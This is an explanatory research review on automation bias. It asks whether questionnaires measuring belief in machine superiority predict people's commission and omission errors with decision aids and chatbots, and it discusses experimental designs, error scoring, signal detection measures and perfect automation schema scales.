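# Do beliefs in machine superiority predict who makes automation bias errors?

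## Automation bias and the beliefs thought to cause it

A decision aid is any system, from a cockpit alarm to a chatbot, that advises a person who makes the final decision. An accurate aid helps, but when the aid is wrong, some users follow it anyway, and when it gives no warning, some miss a problem they would have caught on their own. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. People rely on the aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information themselves. Some people make these errors far more often than others, and one explanation is that they hold different beliefs about machines. Researchers have written questionnaires that measure how strongly a person expects machines to outperform humans. The question is whether the scores predict who makes the errors.

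In recent experiments, general trust in AI predicts who follows wrong AI advice. There is less evidence on whether scales designed to measure belief in machine superiority also predict these errors, because researchers have mostly compared the scales with other trust questionnaires and seldom with counts of actual errors.

The best recent evidence on general trust comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), who ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some of them wrong. When they consulted it and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73% of the time. For each standard deviation increase in trust in AI (roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average), the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than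 overriding it with the correct one were 4.36 times as high.

That factor is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, and a value below 1 means the outcome becomes less likely as the score rises. A factor of 4.36 raises a 50% chance of adopting the wrong answer to about 81%, and an 80% chance to about 95%. The result is limited because Shaw and Nave used a three-item scale of trust in AI, not a scale of belief in machine superiority, and because participants filled it in after the puzzles.

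### Two kinds of error

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka described an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

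An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a gauge enters the red zone, the aid announces nothing, and the student does nothing. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when the student presses the button because the aid announces a red gauge, even though the gauge itself shows a normal value.

Over 100 events, each student with the aid had six chances to make each kind of error. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, so the events were easy enough to notice for someone who was looking. Commission errors were more common, averaging 3.92 out of six. Only one student made none, and 23% made all six. Skitka could not compare that average with the other group, because students without the aid received no advice to follow.

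### Complacency

Complacency is poor monitoring of automation, typically while other tasks compete for the person's attention. A student is complacent if they are so absorbed in the joystick that they don't watch the gauges. A student who sees a normal value on the gauge and presses the button anyway has monitored well enough but given the aid too much weight. Complacency and automation bias overlap most in omission errors, which is one reason the literature has never fully separated them.

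The standard account is a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when people handle several tasks at once, in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects both experts and novices, and teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias, which earlier writers had treated as a special case of biased decision-making, also depends on attention, much as complacency does. They described the two as overlapping results of the same interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. In that model, a belief in machine superiority would be a personal factor.

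Researchers still disagree about the boundary between the two terms. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and used the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction seems worth keeping when testing a belief scale, because people with many things to attend to at once can make omission errors even if they think poorly of the aid.

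Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training can, however, partly reduce it. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka explained the two errors to one group in advance. That group made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training, but their omission errors did not fall. Telling students that they must verify every directive, without explaining the errors, made no reliable difference to either kind.

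### From belief to error, and where the chain can break

The usual explanation of automation bias has three steps. Believing that machines outperform people makes a person trust a given aid more. That trust leads the person to check the aid less, which leads to more errors when the aid is wrong. There is some evidence for each step, but any of them can fail.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) supports the first step. It measured participants' general propensity to trust automation on a five-point scale, then asked how accurate they expected an AI to be, from 0 to 100, before they had seen any results. Each extra point of propensity was associated with an expectation about 8 points higher. The difference was still about 7 points after controlling for AI literacy and need for cognition, the disposition to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. General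 disposition therefore carries over to expectations of a particular system but does not fully determine them, so a person who thinks well of machines in general can still doubt a particular chatbot.

The second step, from trust to less checking, is the weak one. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported the pattern this step predicts: operators used automation they trusted, preferred manual control where they distrusted it, and monitored less the more they trusted. But Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust with actual dependence on automation and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship.

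Both findings can be true. The same operator may rely more on a machine that he or she has come to trust more, while operators who are trusting by temperament rely on machines no more than their colleagues do. A questionnaire that sorts people by their beliefs depends on the relationship between trust and reliance across people, which Patton and Wickens found to be weak.

A person can also make a commission error without checking less. Skitka distinguished people who never look at the other instruments from people who look but discount what they see in favor of the aid. Belief in machine superiority could plausibly cause either behavior. An experiment that records only how often people check will miss the second group.

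Checking an aid less does no harm as long as the aid is right. The aid in Skitka's study gave correct guidance on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. Students without the aid averaged 83.68. Students with it averaged 88.67, responding correctly to about 83 of the 88 events on which the aid was right but to fewer than six of the 12 on which it was wrong.

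Shaw and Nave found the same asymmetry with a chatbot. In their first experiment, participants without AI answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. A strong believer in machines may therefore do very well overall, with the belief reducing their accuracy only when the machine fails.

People also don't need an inflated view of an aid to follow its wrong directives. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones.

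*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants with more favorable attitudes to AI were more likely to use it on a task, while need for cognition did not predict use. This is relevant to automation bias because people must consult a chatbot before they can adopt its mistakes. But use alone is not automation bias, since a person may consult a chatbot often and still check its answers.

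### Disposition and trust in one system

A person's disposition to trust machines is stable and general, and they have it before they first use a particular system. Their trust in that system forms after they use it and partly reflects how well it performed.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tracked the second kind as it developed. Participants discussed five questions in turn with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when participants saw evidence of errors. When the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the correct assistant persuaded people 67% of the time and the incorrect one 21%. Without that feedback, the incorrect assistant persuaded them 48%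 of the time and the correct one 38%.

If this pattern is general, a person's disposition should matter most when they first use a system and wherever they never learn whether its advice was right. With prompt feedback, people should gradually come to rely on the system's record instead. A study that gives feedback after every decision may therefore understate how well a belief scale would predict errors in a job where feedback is rare.

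The timing of the questionnaire matters for the same reason. Skitka asked students after the flights whether the aid had helped them to respond more accurately. Agreement correlated .44 with omission errors and .59 with commission errors among the 39 students in the analysis. These correlations don't show that the belief caused the errors, because a student who had just spent an hour following the aid, with nobody pointing out the mistakes, had good reason to conclude that it helped. The sample is also small. With 39 people, an observed correlation of .44 is compatible with a true value from about .14 to .66.

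Skitka's other measure of belief is harder to use because its reported results conflict. Students estimated how often the aid had missed events or given bad directives. In the table of correlations, students who gave higher estimates made fewer errors, which fits the idea that doubt protects people. But according to the accompanying text, students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. One of the two must have the direction wrong, and the report does not show which.

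Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, as Skitka did, so their scores have the same timing problem. The 2026 study of expected accuracy avoided this problem by measuring propensity first, but it predicted people's expectations, which are only indirectly linked to their errors.

### Three beliefs and a rival

Researchers describe the belief itself with three competing constructs. One, the perfect automation schema, is the belief that automation works nearly perfectly. Researchers usually measure it in two parts: high expectations (automated systems perform very well) and all-or-none thinking (a system either works perfectly or is useless). All-or-none thinking might even protect people from automation bias errors once they have seen the aid fail.

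Propensity to trust technology, described above, is a general readiness to trust machines before encountering any particular one. A closely related trait is complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little.

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. People apply it when something signals that the source is a machine, so they may hold the rule without using it on a given occasion. It is the only one of the three beliefs that directly compares machines with people. Someone can believe automation is nearly flawless, or be ready to trust it, without having a view on whether humans would do worse.

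Need for cognition is the rival predictor because it doesn't measure beliefs about machines. A person who enjoys thinking may work through a problem whatever they believe about the aid, and so catch its mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, each standard deviation increase in need for cognition multiplied the odds of adopting a wrong answer by 0.46, and Jones and colleagues found that high scorers were best able to resist persuasion. If need for cognition explains most of the differences in who makes automation bias errors, a belief scale adds little to the prediction.

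### What a score has to predict

Even a perfectly reliable scale can be useless for predicting errors. Reliability here is how consistently a score measures whatever it measures, from 0 to 1. (Engineers also use the word for how often a machine works correctly.) Researchers often estimate a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises as people's answers to the different items agree more closely. Skitka's two items on whether the aid improved accuracy had an alpha of .95, which is very high.

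Criterion validity is how well a scale's scores relate to the outcome they are meant to predict. For automation bias, that outcome is errors, and a correlation with a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a correlation with errors. Two questionnaires can agree because the same person answers both in the same mood. Patton and Wickens's review also shows that self-reported trust can be a weak predictor of what people do.

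Low reliability also drags down criterion validity, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the error count)

If the true correlation between belief and errors is .50, and the reliability is .80 for the belief scale and .50 for the error count, the experimenter should expect to observe a correlation of about .32. Error counts warrant as much suspicion as questionnaires. With six opportunities per person, as in Skitka's flights, the count is coarse, and a few lapses of attention can move someone from the middle of the range to the top. A weak correlation may therefore mean that belief has little to do with error, or only that the experiment gave people too few chances to make errors.

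## Scoring commission and omission errors

To find out whether a belief scale predicts automation bias, an experimenter needs an error score for each person. The two basic formulas are:

commission rate = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given

omission rate = share of events missed when the aid is silent − share of the same events missed by people working unaided

The formula for omission errors subtracts a baseline because people also miss things when they have no aid. The formula for commission errors has no baseline, but it needs one too, because people can reach the same wrong answer on their own.

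### How Skitka and Mosier separated the two errors

Skitka and Kathleen Mosier designed the simulated flights so that omission errors could not be confused with commission errors. The flights included six unannounced events and six wrong directives. Each set covered two marked points on the map, two single red gauges and two cases of three gauges turning red at once. A red gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who wasn't looking lost the chance to respond.

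The scoring rules also distinguished the two types of error. Any button press after an unannounced event counted as noticing the event, even if the button was wrong. A press counted as a commission error only if it matched what the aid had directed.

Expressed as percentages, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events and those without it 3%, which gives an omission rate of 38 points. The commission rate was 65%. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages from the version that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. (The discussion in Skitka's NASA report puts accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, which does not fit the report's own count of misses.)

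A scale can only predict errors if people differ in how many they make. Skitka's students differed on commission errors: 46% made five or six, and 26% made two or fewer. Omission errors were less useful in the second experiment because 49% of participants made none, so no questionnaire could have predicted differences within that half of the sample. That experiment also had no unaided group, so its average of 1.85 missed events out of six includes an unknown number of lapses that the automated aid didn't cause, though the first experiment suggests there were few.

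Errors that everyone makes are also no use for testing whether beliefs predict who errs. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, also described in Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, an answer that would have predicted that they would not shut down the engine on the warning alone.

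### Errors people would have made alone

When someone's final answer matches wrong advice, they may have followed the advice or made the same mistake independently. A score based on raw agreement counts both cases as automation bias.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the size of the problem. Its 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one block of 40 pairs, they saw an AI's prediction next to the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. The AI was wrong on three pairs in each block.

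In the block where people answered first, 26% of their first answers already matched the AI's prediction on pairs where it was wrong. When the wrong prediction contradicted a correct first answer, people switched to it about 16% of the time. In total, 38% of final answers on these pairs matched the wrong prediction, so counting all of them as commission errors would have more than doubled the commission rate.

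The same arithmetic applies to over-reliance, which Kokje and colleagues report fell from 2.12% of all judgements when the advice was visible from the start to 0.9% when people answered first. The 2.12% includes everyone who would have been wrong anyway, while the 0.9% includes only people who switched. If we count all final answers that match a wrong prediction in both conditions, the figures are 2.12% and 2.82%, so answering first looks slightly worse.

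Shaw and Nave's adoption rate of 73% needs similar caution. In their first experiment, participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and access to a faulty chatbot raised the error rate by 14 percentage points. Some of the people who adopted a wrong answer would presumably have reached it unaided. If people who are weak at such puzzles also tend to trust AI more, trust will appear to predict automation bias even where the advice changed nobody's answer.

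There are two remedies. One is to record a first answer and count only the cases where the advice contradicted it. The other is to add an unaided group. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used both in reanalysing ten datasets with about 41,000 judgements. Where they had no first answers, they inferred acceptance case by case:

acceptance rate = change in answers toward the AI / share of the unaided group that disagreed with the AI

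Suppose 60% of people working unaided give an answer that differs from a wrong suggestion, and 45% of people who have seen the suggestion do. The advice reduced disagreement by 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is 25%.

This gives a fair average, but it can't be used to score individuals, which a test of a belief scale requires. The subtraction in the omission formula has the same limit, because taking 3% off every student's score changes neither the ranking of students nor the correlation between belief and errors. An unaided group shows whether automation bias occurred, but identifying who was prone to it requires a baseline for each person, either from first answers or from a block of cases that the person handles without the aid.

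Collecting first answers has drawbacks. It can leave too few cases to score. In the face-matching study, removing the cases where the first answer matched the prediction left each participant with an average of only about two wrong predictions to resist, and a score based on two cases is very unreliable. People of different ability are also scored on different cases, since weaker participants are scored only on the ones they could solve. Giving a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. Kokje and colleagues found that people followed advice less often once they had committed to an answer that contradicted it. For a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start, a separate unaided block is probably the better baseline.

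The baseline should come from unaided cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Because they had suggestions throughout, the 60-point gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

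The choice of denominator also matters when people can choose whether to consult the aid. In another of the face-matching experiments, participants could ask for the AI's prediction and did so on 27% of trials. Someone who believes strongly in machines might ask more often but accept wrong advice at the same rate as everyone else, and so make more errors without having a higher commission rate. An experimenter should report the error rate both over all cases where the aid would have been wrong and over only those where the person saw its advice.

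### A lower commission rate can mean worse judgement

Suppose two reviewers each check 40 suggestions from an AI, 30 correct and 10 wrong. Every case has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong suggestion yields the right answer. Reviewer A rejects two wrong suggestions and one correct one. Reviewer B rejects seven wrong suggestions and 12 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
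| Correct suggestions accepted, of 30 | 29 | 18 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, of 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Commission rate | 80% | 30% |
| Correct judgements, of 40 | 31 | 25 |

A is far more biased than B by commission rate, but makes six more correct judgements because B rejects so much good advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* recommends comparing an aided person with both the unaided person and the aid alone. The aid alone scores 30 here, so A's checking adds one correct judgement and B's removes five.

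B may still be the better choice if wrong suggestions are dangerous. It accepts five fewer wrong suggestions than A but rejects 11 more correct ones, so it does less total harm if accepting a wrong suggestion is more than 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

Signal detection theory separates the two things that the commission rate mixes: how well a person tells good advice from bad, and how willing they are to accept advice of either kind. Berger and colleagues treat accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The formulas are:

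d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means a person accepts good and bad advice equally often. The value of c is negative when a person tends to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it.

A's hit rate is 29/30 and false alarm rate is 8/10, which gives d′ = 1.83 − 0.84 = 0.99. B's rates are 18/30 and 3/10, which gives d′ = 0.25 + 0.52 = 0.78. The values of c are −1.34 for A and 0.14 for B. With so few suggestions, the gap of 0.21 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.8, so it is not evidence that A judges advice better. The gap of 1.47 in c has a standard error of about 0.4, so the reviewers clearly differ in their willingness to reject suggestions.

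*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that a hit or false alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, and that such rates are common when a test contains few errors. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the number of opportunities, so a student who made all six of Skitka's commission errors would score 6.5/7, or 93%. Peh and colleagues define a hit the other way round, as correcting an error. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one used.

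Peh and colleagues also give the threshold that a rational checker should use. In terms of advice, a person should reject a suggestion when the evidence is this many times more likely if the suggestion is wrong than if it is right:

threshold = (share of correct advice / share of wrong advice) × (cost of rejecting correct advice / cost of accepting wrong advice)

With 30 correct and 10 wrong suggestions and equal costs, the threshold is 3. A person who expects the aid to be right 95% of the time would set it at 19. Belief in machine superiority could inflate a person's estimate of how often the aid is right, which would shift c but not d′. If believers also stop looking at the other evidence, d′ should fall because they have less information. A study that reports both c and d′ can therefore help distinguish people who look at the other evidence but discount it from people who don't look.

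There is some evidence that c can shift without a change in d′, but it does not yet come from a belief scale. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. All three versions with a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before reporting a theme, shifting c by between −0.19 and −0.34. The tools alone produced no significant shift. The conditions did not differ significantly in d′ or overall accuracy.

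In that experiment, d′ measured how well people detected themes, not directly how well they judged advice. The finding also concerns a change in the interface, and differences in belief between people might have different effects. Still, Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task predicted d′ but had no effect on c, which suggests that ability and willingness have different causes. If so, a belief scale and a test of skill could both predict commission errors while barely correlating with each other.

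In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they mostly kept their own answer. A stronger belief in machines might improve accuracy in such a population, since the AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

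### Current measures of reliance

Recent work on AI advice seldom uses the terms commission and omission. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They found no agreed measure. The most relevant ones for testing a belief scale are these:

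| Measure | What it counts | Studies, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's | 8 |
| Switch fraction | First answers that people change after seeing the advice | 8 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted | 13 |
| Under-reliance | Correct advice rejected | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer when the person was wrong and the AI right | 10 |
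| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept when the person was right and the AI wrong | 9 |

Relative self-reliance is the closest measure to what a belief scale should predict. When there are two possible answers, subtracting it from 1 gives the commission rate among cases the person had answered correctly before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance measures the benefit of taking advice. Reporting both is much like reporting hits and false alarms, because a person who accepts all advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

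Studies use two definitions of over-reliance. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, receives advice giving the same answer, and keeps it. Ten of the 22 studies used the older approach, which counts this as over-reliance. Another ten used the approach based on the two relative measures, which leaves the case out. Raees and Papangelis describe a third approach, used in two studies, which classes it as detrimental reliance. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour, and the difference would be largest on hard tasks, where people make many mistakes of their own.

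For numerical answers, researchers can also use weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that weight of advice is the only common measure that extends beyond discrete choices.

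All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, that a person may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, and that influence builds up over many turns with no single moment of acceptance. They propose measuring outcomes, such as whether the person achieved what they wanted. That makes sense for judging a product, but using it to test a belief scale brings back the earlier problem that a bad outcome may come from the person's own mistakes. Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by using tasks with known answers, as Shaw and Nave did, or by planting a fixed number of errors among true statements and scoring each statement separately.

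### Omission errors need a silent aid

People can't make omission errors with an aid that gives advice on every case. These errors require a person to be watching for something that the aid normally announces but sometimes fails to. These failures must be fairly rare, because people will learn to look for themselves if the aid often misses problems.

Omission errors take a lot of time and setup to measure. Each of Skitka's students flew for about 67 minutes and had only six opportunities to make one. The students also needed independent instruments that showed the correct readings, and another demanding task, since someone with nothing else to do can watch the gauges.

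Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain why the two errors may have different causes. They use an earlier distinction between compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (not acting because the system gave no warning). Reliance here is narrower than in the measures above, where it covers any use of advice. Their main example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A radiologist reading the mammogram then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers and cases, even among readers who said they mistrusted it.

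Believing too much in the software is only one explanation for a missed cancer. A reader may end the search early, take the absence of a mark as evidence that a feature is harmless, or demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose mammogram has no marks. But false marks take time and attention to dismiss, and an overloaded reader can miss a cancer without having relied on the software at all. Alberdi and colleagues argue that overload could hurt performance even on cases where the software is right. There is no obvious reason why a belief scale would predict errors caused by overload, so an experiment on omissions should keep the number of false alarms low or vary it deliberately.

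People can also make omission errors with a chatbot. Someone might ask it to check a contract for mistakes and then miss the ones it didn't mention. An experimenter could test this by having the same people check two comparable documents with planted errors, one with a review that flags only some of the errors and one with no review.

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of beliefs or traits score omission errors, but very few appear to. Raees and Papangelis list eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, all of which require the AI to give advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as errors of commission. Shaw and Nave counted how often people adopted wrong answers, and Jones and colleagues measured persuasion toward them. Skitka correlated beliefs with omissions, but in only 39 students, who answered the questions after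 the flights. Unless a study's methods describe an aid that sometimes gave no advice, a correlation between a belief scale and over-reliance concerns only commission errors.

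## Perfect automation schema scales

The perfect automation schema is a natural starting point for measuring people's beliefs in machine superiority because it is close to the everyday idea that some people think machines don't make mistakes. In psychology, a schema is a set of expectations that people bring to a new situation. Two questionnaires measure this one, the first from 2015 and the second from 2023. Both predict some of what people report about their trust in machines, although studies disagree about which half of the 2015 questionnaire predicts it. No published study appears to show that either questionnaire predicts commission or omission errors.

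### Ratings and behaviour that did not match

The idea came from experiments in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the task. Students saw about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained one soldier. An automated aid showed either a red circle with the word "present" or a green circle with the word "absent". The experimenters told students that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate, depending on their group.

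When students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, their error rate was .27 on photographs where the aid was wrong and .13 where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted this as over-reliance. The gap is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because someone who gives good advice the right weight will also make more errors when it is wrong. They also do not report an error rate for students working unaided.

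In related experiments, students answered first and then saw the aid's answers. Afterwards, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

A year later, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) published the comparison that led to the schema. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* reported three experiments, with nearly 275 students, that compared reliance on automated aids with reliance on human ones. The students favoured the automated aids in questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to neglect good help from an automated aid than from a human one.

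Dzindolet and colleagues explained the mismatch by assuming that people expect automation to be perfect. They will therefore rate an automated aid highly before using it. When the aid makes a mistake, it stands out because it contradicts this expectation, and people lose a lot of trust in the aid. They lose less trust in a human helper who makes the same mistake, because they already expect humans to make mistakes.

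Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema because what students reported about machines did not match how they used them. This is a reason to be cautious about using a questionnaire on the schema to predict errors.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) followed trust over time in three more studies of the soldier task. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

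None of these studies measured how strongly each student held the schema. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a later paper on a related scale, says early researchers observed that people with stronger schemas lost more trust after errors. But the link was only a hypothesis until 2015 because no questionnaire existed to test it. The 2003 paper ended by calling for research on individual differences and for better self-report measures of trust.

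### Whether people in general expect perfection

More recent evidence casts doubt on whether the schema describes people in general. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2023 with a simulated medical X-ray task. Participants received advice labelled as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. For each participant, the advice was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

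Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and ranked their reliability in the same order. Trust fell when the advice became imperfect and recovered afterwards, but participants forgave all three advisers about equally. This contradicts both parts of the original idea, that people expect the most from machines and are less forgiving when they fail. Rieger and colleagues concluded that people have an *imperfect* automation schema.

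Other recent writers still treat the schema as common. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes it as what people assume about a machine before they see it work, and gives the example of users who trusted ChatGPT's output before it turned out to contain invented citations. The example is plausible, but the paper also gives the appeal of a useful tool as a reason for this early trust, so the example doesn't show whether the trust came from a belief in perfect machines.

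Even if Rieger and colleagues are right, a questionnaire could still be useful, because their result concerns the average person and predicting who makes errors depends on differences between people. Some people may think machines are nearly flawless even if the population's average expectations are modest. The result does remove one argument for the scale, which is that it measures how strongly each person holds a schema that everyone has.

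### Opposite predictions before and after a failure

The schema predicts more commission errors at first, because people who expect the aid to be nearly perfect have little reason to check it. Once they notice a failure, the schema predicts fewer, because they stop trusting the aid. A single error count for the whole experiment combines the errors from before and after that point.

For example, suppose an aid gives ten wrong recommendations over a session. A strong believer follows 90% of them until noticing a failure and 30% afterwards. A moderate person follows 60% throughout. The believer's expected number of commission errors depends on when the first failure becomes obvious:

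| Wrong recommendations before the believer notices a failure | Believer's commission errors, of 10 | Moderate person's commission errors, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 6 |
| All 10 | 9.0 | 6 |

In the second row, the belief has a large effect on behaviour at every stage, yet the two people end with the same score. An experimenter who correlated belief with total errors would find no correlation. Two experimenters who placed the obvious failures at different points could also correctly find correlations with opposite signs.

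The remedy is for the experimenter to reveal a failure to everyone at a fixed point and score errors before and after it separately. If participants have to discover a failure themselves, those who check carefully will find one early and those who don't may never find one, so each person's checking will determine whether their errors count as before or after the failure.

Participants also have less need to rely on their general expectations if the experimenter says at the start that the aid is right 75% of the time, or explains why it sometimes fails. Skitka told students that the aid could fail, which probably weakened any effect of the schema in those flights. The effect might be larger in a workplace where nobody gives such a warning.

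The second prediction, that disappointed believers make fewer errors, is also uncertain. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how accurate an imperfect aid is, and suggests the schema may be the reason. But a low estimate does not guarantee caution, as Skitka's students showed.

### The 2015 scale

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for the schema. Researchers usually cite the paper under the name of another of its four authors, Stephanie Merritt. The questionnaire has separate subscales for high expectations and all-or-none thinking, since someone could easily hold one belief without the other. An engineer might expect a system to be right 99% of the time and regard the other 1% as normal, while another person might expect little from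 machines and treat each mistake as proof that the machine is broken.

Participants rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, describe an eight-item version, but at least one other study used seven items, so researchers should check which version they have before comparing averages. They should also calculate reliability in their own sample. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both subscales had an alpha of .82, which is good for such short scales, but Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, who wrote the 2023 replacement, describe the original's internal consistency as poor.

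Huber and colleagues tested the questionnaire in two studies. Participants filled it in, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted the aids. The items grouped into the two expected factors. The factors were also associated with two existing measures, propensity to trust machines and trust in a specific aid, in ways that suggested the new questionnaire measured something related but distinct.

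The two factors were only weakly related, however. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict this loss. Huber and colleagues suggested treating the two as separate constructs, with all-or-none thinking as the better measure of the schema. In their view, the high expectations factor is closer to a general propensity to trust machines.

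Trust fell most among people who regard any error as disqualifying, whether or not they had expected much from the automation. This changes what the schema means, because Dzindolet and colleagues had described one process, in which high expectations make failures shocking. If that were right, the people with the highest expectations should have lost the most trust.

The result also means researchers should not add the subscales into one total. High expectations should lead to more commission errors, but all-or-none thinking should lead to fewer once people have seen the automation fail. If high expectations correlated .20 with errors and all-or-none thinking correlated −.20, a total that weighted them equally would correlate zero. When a paper reports only a single "perfect automation" score, readers can't tell whether the subscales cancelled each other out.

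### Conflicting results about trust

Three later studies with the same questionnaire found the reverse of the 2015 pattern. Two used a simulator in which people worked with a robot. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. In all three, people with higher expectations trusted the system more, and all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust.

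The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different outcomes. Huber and colleagues measured how far trust fell after errors, while the three later studies measured how much people trusted the system. High expectations could plausibly raise a person's initial trust, and all-or-none thinking could determine how much of it remains after a failure. If so, all-or-none thinking would have little effect on people who had seen few failures, which may describe the F-16 pilots.

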